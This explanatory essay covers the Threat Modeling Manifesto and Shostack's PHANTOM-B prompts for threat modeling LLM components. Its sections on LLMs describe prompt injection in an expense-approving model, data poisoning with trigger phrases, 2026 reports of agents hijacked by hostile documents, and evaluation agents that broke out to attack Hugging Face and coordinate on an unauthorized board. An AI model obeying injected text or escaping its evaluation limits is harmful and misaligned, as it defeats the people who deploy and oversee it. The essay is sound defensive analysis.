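Managers have to approve those two hours, and the Manifesto is partly for them. SC Magazine's *New manifesto offers CISOs an agile guide to threat modeling* traces it to a handful of researchers who began discussing the idea in June 2020 and gradually brought in others. The fifteen authors included consultants, corporate security staff and Kim Wuyts, a privacy researcher at the Belgian university KU Leuven. They were frustrated with how organizations did threat modeling. One of them, Alyssa Miller, said that people saw it as a "big, onerous, really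 heavy weight methodology" that belonged to the security department. So the authors wrote in plain English, left out instructions for any particular method, and answered the question of who should threat model with "You. Everyone."

The Threat Modeling Manifesto takes its format from the Agile Manifesto, a 2001 statement by software developers who preferred short cycles of work to detailed long-term plans. Each of its five values ranks one good thing above another. It then lists four principles, five "patterns" to adopt and four "anti-patterns" to avoid. Many of these overlap, and they amount to four main requirements for a team.

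The Threat Modeling Manifesto values "people and collaboration over processes, methodologies, and tools". One of its principles is that people reach a common understanding through dialog and then record it in documents. Its Varied Viewpoints pattern calls for a diverse group that includes subject experts. The opposite is the Hero Threat Modeler, a gifted individual everyone else relies on.

Two of the Manifesto's values are "a journey of understanding" over a snapshot and "continuous refinement" over a single delivery. Two of its principles are that threat modeling should be done early and often, and that it should fit the way the organization develops software, covering a manageable part of the system each time.

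The Threat Modeling Manifesto values finding and fixing design issues over "checkbox compliance", and doing threat modeling over talking about it. One of its principles is that results are meaningful when stakeholders get something of value from them. It also lists an anti-pattern called Admiration for the Problem, which is analyzing a flaw at length without looking for a solution.

The remaining items concern method. Systematic Approach means structuring the work so that it is thorough and reproducible, while Informed Creativity means leaving room for craft. Useful Toolkit means using tools that save effort and make results repeatable and measurable. Theory into Practice means using techniques that have worked in the field and suit local needs. Tendency to Overfocus is the mistake of paying too much attention to attackers, assets or techniques and losing the big picture. Perfect Representation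 is the mistake of searching for a single ideal diagram.

Some of this advice is hard to combine. The Manifesto asks teams to take one manageable part at a time, but under "Tendency to Overfocus" it also warns them that parts may depend on each other, and it doesn't explain how to account for those dependencies while working on one part.

Avoiding two of the anti-patterns could change a meeting considerably. A security expert might read the expense team a list of threats, after which everyone argues for 40 minutes about whether the diagram should include the backup server. To avoid the Hero Threat Modeler, the expert could ask questions instead. A payroll clerk who had been silent might then mention that managers give their passwords to assistants before going on vacation. To avoid Perfect Representation, the team could leave the diagram alone and draw a second one showing the stages a claim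 goes through. They might then notice that a claim returns to "approved" whenever the payment service is slow to reply, so the server pays it twice.

### The letter to CISA and the capabilities document

The Threat Modeling Manifesto group returned to the Hero Threat Modeler in a June 2023 letter to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The letter gives practical reasons against leaving the work to a few specialists. The specialists have to learn about every new feature, meetings have to wait until they are free, and a reviewer never finds anything done quite the way they would have done it.

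CISA had published guidance that April urging manufacturers to make software "secure by design". The guidance mentioned a "tailored threat model" but didn't define it. The seventeen signatories asked the agency to define the term, give threat modeling a larger role and advise customers to ask vendors whether they do it. They also suggested adding the Manifesto and three of their own books to the reading list.

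The signatories were less sure what CISA's call for "radical transparency" should mean. They had debated, without agreeing, whether a company should publish its whole threat model, only the threats it had dealt with or only those it hadn't, and whether it should show these to customers or to everyone. They did dismiss the worry about giving attackers a roadmap, writing that attackers are "doing just fine without roadmaps".

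CISA's revised October 2023 guidance recommends that manufacturers "publish high-level threat models", according to the law firm ZwillGen. The letter may have helped, but it was one of many responses. Wheeler (2023) notes in *Secure by Design* that the guidance grew from 14 to 36 pages after feedback from hundreds of people and organizations.

Shostack later took a firmer position with Loren Kohnfelder, who co-wrote the 1999 STRIDE memo and reviewed the Manifesto before publication. In *Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025), they argue that a customer can't judge whether a product is "secure" without knowing which threats its designers considered. A published model could show a hospital whether a device checks the data it receives or leaves that to the hospital's own systems. Their examples include Apple and Google, which published the risks of their COVID exposure notifications. Kohnfelder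 and Shostack think this answered critics who had been objecting to imagined designs.

They also argue that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act effectively requires public threat models, because it requires a risk assessment in a product's technical documentation. This claim goes too far, since technical documentation isn't necessarily public. They call their work a position paper and did not formally survey companies that publish their threat models.

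The other follow-up, *Threat Modeling Capabilities*, is for organizations that already do some threat modeling. The Threat Modeling Manifesto group wrote it over most of 2023. Miller and Marc French had left the group, and Sarah-Jane Madden and Sebastien Deleersnyder had joined. It catalogs what an organization should be able to do in seven areas: strategy, education, creating threat models, acting on them, communications, measurement and program management. One capability is having criteria for when a threat model is finished, which Microsoft's teams had lacked. The group considered a maturity model, which would have ranked organizations by level, but decided a catalog would be useful sooner.

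The catalog is more bureaucratic than the Manifesto. It includes written rules that make threat modeling mandatory, which could easily produce the checkbox compliance the authors dislike. It also lists "Quantified Risk Management" as a capability. Shostack was one of the fifteen authors but has grown hostile to risk calculations, so the catalog is better read as a compromise than as his own view.

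### Agreement as evidence

The Manifesto records what fifteen practitioners agreed on and cites no measurements. Its authors describe it as a distillation of their "collective threat modeling knowledge", meant to inform, educate and inspire others. Agreement is a reasonable basis for that, especially among people who favor different methods. But the authors also say they believe following it "will result in more effective and more productive threat modeling", a prediction that no published study seems to have tested. Several of them sell books, training or software for threat modeling, so they have an interest in more people taking it up.

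Much of the Manifesto's advice would be hard to test, because few people oppose useful tools or varied viewpoints. Its warning against the Hero Threat Modeler rests on a more definite claim, that "everyone can and should do it". The students in Scandariato's study partly support this claim. They found real threats but missed most of those on the researchers' list, which is a reason to include beginners but not to leave out experts.

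Some researchers treat the Manifesto as a standard. *QuantTM* (2024), which presents a method for estimating what threats would cost a business, uses the Manifesto's five patterns as criteria for evaluating the method. Meeting these criteria shows that the method fits what experienced practitioners recommend, but not that it finds more threats or estimates costs correctly. *AegisShield* (2025) cites the Manifesto's principles to support simplifying and automating threat modeling with AI. The Useful Toolkit pattern favors tools that save effort, but the Manifesto ranks collaboration above tools, so it gives little support to automation that replaces the team's discussion.

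## Applying the framework to machine learning and large language models

Machine learning takes up about a page of Shostack's 2014 book. In the chapter on experimental approaches, he noted that companies had begun using learning systems to filter spam and detect attacks, and that attackers had begun targeting those systems. He borrowed a classification from a 2011 paper by Huang and colleagues, which sorts such attacks by method (corrupting the training data or probing the finished system), by the damage they do and by how targeted they are. For example, an attacker might feed a spam filter misleading messages until it blocks so much real mail that its owner switches it off. Shostack called this a "second-order threat", relevant when a team uses machine learning to defend against another threat.

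That view became too narrow once companies built LLMs into their products. *Strategy for threat modeling AI*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, instead sets out a grid with two axes. One is whether a company trains its own LLM, operates a model that somebody else trained, or calls a provider's model over the internet. The other is whether people use the LLM for offense (writing phishing emails), defense (filtering spam), business (a customer service chatbot) or software development, of which the 2014 passage covers only defense.

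The threats depend on how a company uses AI. A company that operates a chatbot for its customers has to supply the safety measures itself, while one that calls a provider's model has to worry about what it discloses in each call. Shostack complains that much AI risk guidance doesn't make clear which situation it covers. Some of it also assigns tasks that nobody will do, such as regularly reviewing an LLM's output, which he says businesses won't pay for.

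### PHANTOM-B

The July white paper *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) gives eight prompts for asking what can go wrong with the LLM parts of a system. The prompts, whose initials spell the paper's name, are prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization, non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases.

Shostack's list came from client work and the second edition of his book. In *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, a post for Shostack's firm, Dandy describes engineers who spent an afternoon on an existing catalog of AI threats and kept finding things they already knew from STRIDE. Shostack therefore tried to leave out whatever ordinary security work should catch, and the resulting list fits on a wallet card.

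PHANTOM-B is for people who call LLMs. Under the white paper's definition, a company that runs a downloaded model on its own hardware is also a caller, so PHANTOM-B covers two of the grid's three ways to run an LLM. In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, Shostack says he left out the third, training, because he wanted to stick to what product teams can control. For training, he recommends a risk analysis by the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning.

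The list also contains no defenses. Shostack left them out because other sources cover them and they change faster than the threats do. PHANTOM-B therefore helps a team answer "What can go wrong?", but the team needs other sources to decide what to do about it.

A team still applies STRIDE to the whole system and uses PHANTOM-B only for the LLM and the software that communicates with it. Ordinary data flow diagrams can show both. Shostack intends the eight items as prompts, not categories, so a team that finds a real threat needn't worry about which letter it belongs under.

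### An LLM that approves expenses

Suppose the company with the expense application hands approvals over to an LLM. The server sends each claim, its receipt and the expenses policy to a provider's model, which returns either "approve" or "refer to a manager". The team adds a rectangle for the provider, two arrows and a trust boundary to the diagram. Using STRIDE, the team can already identify one threat there, since pharmacy receipts could disclose an employee's illness to the provider. The team then goes through the eight prompts.

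An LLM takes in its operator's instructions and its users' input as one run of text, which makes prompt injection possible. An attacker can type the injection into a chatbot, hide it in a document or web page, or spread it over several messages to get past filters. Shostack's website contains a comment asking any LLM that summarizes the page to praise his courses. In his example of an LLM that reviews expenses, a claim includes a story about a grandmother who thought it "better to approve them and keep employee loyalty" than to argue about expenses outside the policy. With no other controls, he writes, a stay at the Ritz would "sail on through". He doesn't report testing this on a model. The potential harm depends on what the LLM is allowed to do. If the server refers every claim over $200 to a manager, the LLM can wrongly approve at most $200 per claim.

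Hallucination means output that conflicts with facts, mathematics or common sense, such as a reference to a book that doesn't exist. Shostack stresses that the same statistical process produces both right and wrong answers. The approver might cite a nonexistent policy clause, or read $480 on a crumpled receipt as $48. He also calls LLMs "shockingly bad at math", a claim that was already out of date when he published it. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an OpenAI model had disproved a famous 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and stronger results have followed.

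Anthropomorphization is treating the LLM as a person. The team might write "Do not approve alcohol" in the instructions and then rely on that instruction as if they had told a manager who would feel guilty about disobeying. In his white paper, Shostack asks whether such an instruction might even make the forbidden behavior more likely. A month later, the Shostack + Friends Blog summary of his Black Hat talk stated that these instructions "tend to backfire", but neither source gives evidence.

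Non-explainability matters when someone is entitled to a reason. For example, an employee may ask why the system keeps referring her claims to a manager. If the team asks the LLM, it will get a plausible explanation that may have nothing to do with how the LLM produced the output. Submitting the claim again may also produce a different result, which makes the fault hard to trace.

Training issues include junk that a developer collected by accident and data that someone planted. Shostack cites research by Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that roughly 250 documents were enough to poison models of very different sizes. A poisoned model might approve any claim that contains a certain phrase. The expense team can't change the training data, but it can consider the risk when choosing a model.

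Over-reliance is accepting an LLM's output because it saves effort or lets people avoid responsibility. One of Shostack's students called an LLM's diagram "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries, which the class had just discussed. In the expense application, managers might approve referred claims without opening the receipts. This prompt also covers how much power the LLM has. If the team gives the LLM the payment service's password, it can do anything the password allows.

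"Missing security engineering" is a catch-all for ordinary mistakes, which become more likely when a team rushes to ship. For example, a developer might put the provider's access key in the browser code, where any employee could copy it. This category is mainly a reminder to return to STRIDE.

The last prompt is biases. The approver might refer claims with Spanish receipts more often than identical claims with English ones, which could violate anti-discrimination law. The team can test for this by submitting the same claim in both languages. Shostack separates bias from poisoning because bias is usually accidental and people can disagree about the right baseline.

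The white paper's instructions contain nine questions for these eight prompts. The extra question is whether the team controls what data the LLM can access and where that data might go. It is a good question, but STRIDE's information disclosure category already covers it, so Shostack hasn't removed the overlap entirely.

### Does PHANTOM-B find more threats?

Shostack compares PHANTOM-B with several alternatives, using ratings he assigned himself. The alternatives include MITRE's ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems; OWASP's Top 10 risks for LLM applications; and SAIF, Google's framework for securing AI.

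| Tool | Effort to learn | Effort to use | Distinctness of threats | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHANTOM-B | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Google SAIF | Medium | Low | High | High |
| OWASP Top 10 | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| ATLAS | High | High | Medium | High |

Even by these ratings, SAIF is worse than PHANTOM-B only in being harder to learn, and it offers more detail. Shostack also rates MAESTRO, a method for systems of AI agents, as very hard to learn, on the grounds that it doesn't use his four questions.

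He says his firm "developed and validated" PHANTOM-B with large cloud companies and banks, and that a team can apply it in under an hour. He does not name the clients or give trial data, and there seems to be no independent evaluation.

The nearest evidence is about other threat modeling methods. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried three of them on a small company's system that uses LLMs to read customers' emails and write market reports. They compared the results with OWASP's list. All three methods found data poisoning, and two found prompt injection. None found threats from misinformation, the software supply chain or "excessive agency", which means giving an LLM too much power.

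PHANTOM-B covers misinformation under hallucination and excessive agency under over-reliance, so it might have done better on those two. The supply chain would mostly fall under missing security engineering, which offers little guidance. Seven members of the company's development team read the results and, in their answers, emphasized checklists, short training sessions and a connection to their ticketing system. A wallet card fits the request for checklists well.

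### Prompt injection in 2026

Shostack calls prompt injection "currently unsolvable", and events in 2026 mostly support him. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July, all through the same underlying flaw. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reports that only 11 of 100 agents in commercial use withstood a single hostile document, though this comes from one assessment, so the exact number matters less than the general picture. More training isn't a reliable remedy either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes research in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may consist of one attack repeated.

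Changing the design of the system produced a better result. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports on a safeguard for agents that pass work to each other. No attack succeeded against it on one benchmark. On another, agents using it completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks on average than when each agent had its own safeguard.

A safeguard of this kind could stop an expense claim from triggering another action, such as a payment to a stranger. It would do less about the grandmother story, because the approver has to read the claim to judge it. A persuasive story can sway that judgment without triggering any other action, but the $200 limit works in both cases.

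### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 agents took part in the attack and about 1,200 used the board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were trying to work out how to get past the evaluation.

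The following comparison with PHANTOM-B is an interpretation made with hindsight and comes from neither METR nor Shostack. Over-reliance seems the most useful prompt, because it covers what an LLM controls and whether that creates new ways to attack. Someone using it might have asked what the agents could reach outside the test. Missing security engineering raises the related question of how well the test environment was isolated. Anthropomorphization could have exposed any assumption that the agents would respect the limits of a test as a conscientious employee would. Prompt injection would have helped less, since the agents weren't following an outsider's instructions.

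None of the eight prompts covers cooperation among many agents. A team applies the list to each LLM component in turn, but the threat from a shared message board appears only when components combine. In 2006, Hernan and colleagues admitted a similar gap in STRIDE. OpenAI trains its own models, so it isn't the kind of user Shostack had in mind.

### LLMs as threat modelers

Shostack has been more doubtful about having LLMs do the threat modeling. In *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, a 2025 post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he wrote that he did not expect "decent threat modeling from chatbots anytime soon". He doubted their accuracy and worried even more about how people would read the results. Readers tend to take confident writing as a sign of knowledge, they skim long and tedious output, and they need some skill at making threat models to judge one. He allowed that an LLM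 might still be better than untrained people or no threat modeling at all.

Shostack describes examples from his first course on threat modeling with AI in *Lessons from Threat Modeling Intensive With AI*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. One student gave ChatGPT the same prompt three times and got 20 threats on one run and 44 on another. Some students got more than 50 pages of output, which nobody wanted to review. One participant said, "Before this course, I would have accepted this as a good threat model!"

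Shostack found LLMs more reliable on small tasks, and Shostack + Friends Blog suggests using an LLM to check each planned feature for security problems. His own trial wasn't very convincing. The LLM reported that it couldn't open the checklist he had told it to use, then rewrote the feature's description anyway. It changed "a user" who wanted to edit a list to "a privileged user" who wanted to do so "securely". Adding "privileged" changes who may use the feature, and adding "securely" doesn't tell a developer what to build.

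Shostack was still critical in May 2026, when Shostack + Friends Blog's *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling* examined an answer by Anthropic's Claude about a small web program. He rightly says that the answer's list of "assets" is hard to act on because it mixes things worth stealing with methods of attack and their effects. He also objects that the answer starts from assets and attackers instead of his four questions, which is a disagreement about method. The answer did identify specific flaws in the code, including passwords stored as plain text.

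Shostack has commercial interests in both using LLMs for threat modeling and threat modeling LLMs themselves. He sells courses on both, and he sits on the advisory board of IriusRisk, which makes AI tools for threat modeling.

An early experiment supports his worry about persuasion. In *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, Mbaka and Tuma (2024) asked 41 master's students to tell ten real threats from ten bogus ones. Each student had a data flow diagram, ChatGPT-3.5, both or neither.

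| Help available | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| ChatGPT | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 |

Students with ChatGPT accepted more threats, both real and bogus, and those who also had a diagram could hardly tell the two apart. Every student with ChatGPT took the first advice it gave. This was a small pilot with a model that is now very old, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about current LLMs. Students may still be as ready to accept the first answer.

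In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) compared ThreMoLIA, their own tool built on GPT-5, with Microsoft's older, rule-based Threat Modeling Tool. They tested both on two applications in which security trainers had planted 70 known vulnerabilities. ThreMoLIA's threats covered 65 of them and Microsoft's covered 39. ThreMoLIA also caught all ten flaws in a bank's AI customer support, none of which Microsoft's tool found.

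The figure of 65 combines runs in which ThreMoLIA also had project documents. With only the diagrams and descriptions, it covered 53, which is the fairer comparison and still a clear lead. But Adamov and colleagues measured only recall. They did not count false or useless threats, so a tool that produced 50 pages would not score lower for it, and Shostack's complaint about output that nobody reads still stands.

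*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, tested whether an LLM could add to its authors' existing list of threats. They ran STRIDE-GPT, a tool that applies STRIDE with an LLM, once on each of five versions of the system. The five runs produced 124 threat scenarios, all of which matched threats already on the list. An LLM did the matching, and both analyses used the same definitions, which may have increased the agreement. On this evidence, such a tool is more useful to a team starting from nothing than to experts who have already listed the threats.

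### The second edition

Shostack's revised book will soon cover these developments. *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security in an AI World* is on schedule for publication on February 2, 2027, according to the Shostack + Friends Blog. An earlier Barnes & Noble listing gave the date as December 22, 2026. About half of the text is new or heavily rewritten.

The table of contents in Shostack + Associates' *Supplemental materials for Threat Modeling* includes two new chapters, "Threats to LLMs" and "LLM Models and Defenses". The second title suggests that the book will supply some of the defenses that PHANTOM-B leaves out. The chapter that contains the 2014 page on machine learning is moving to the book's website.
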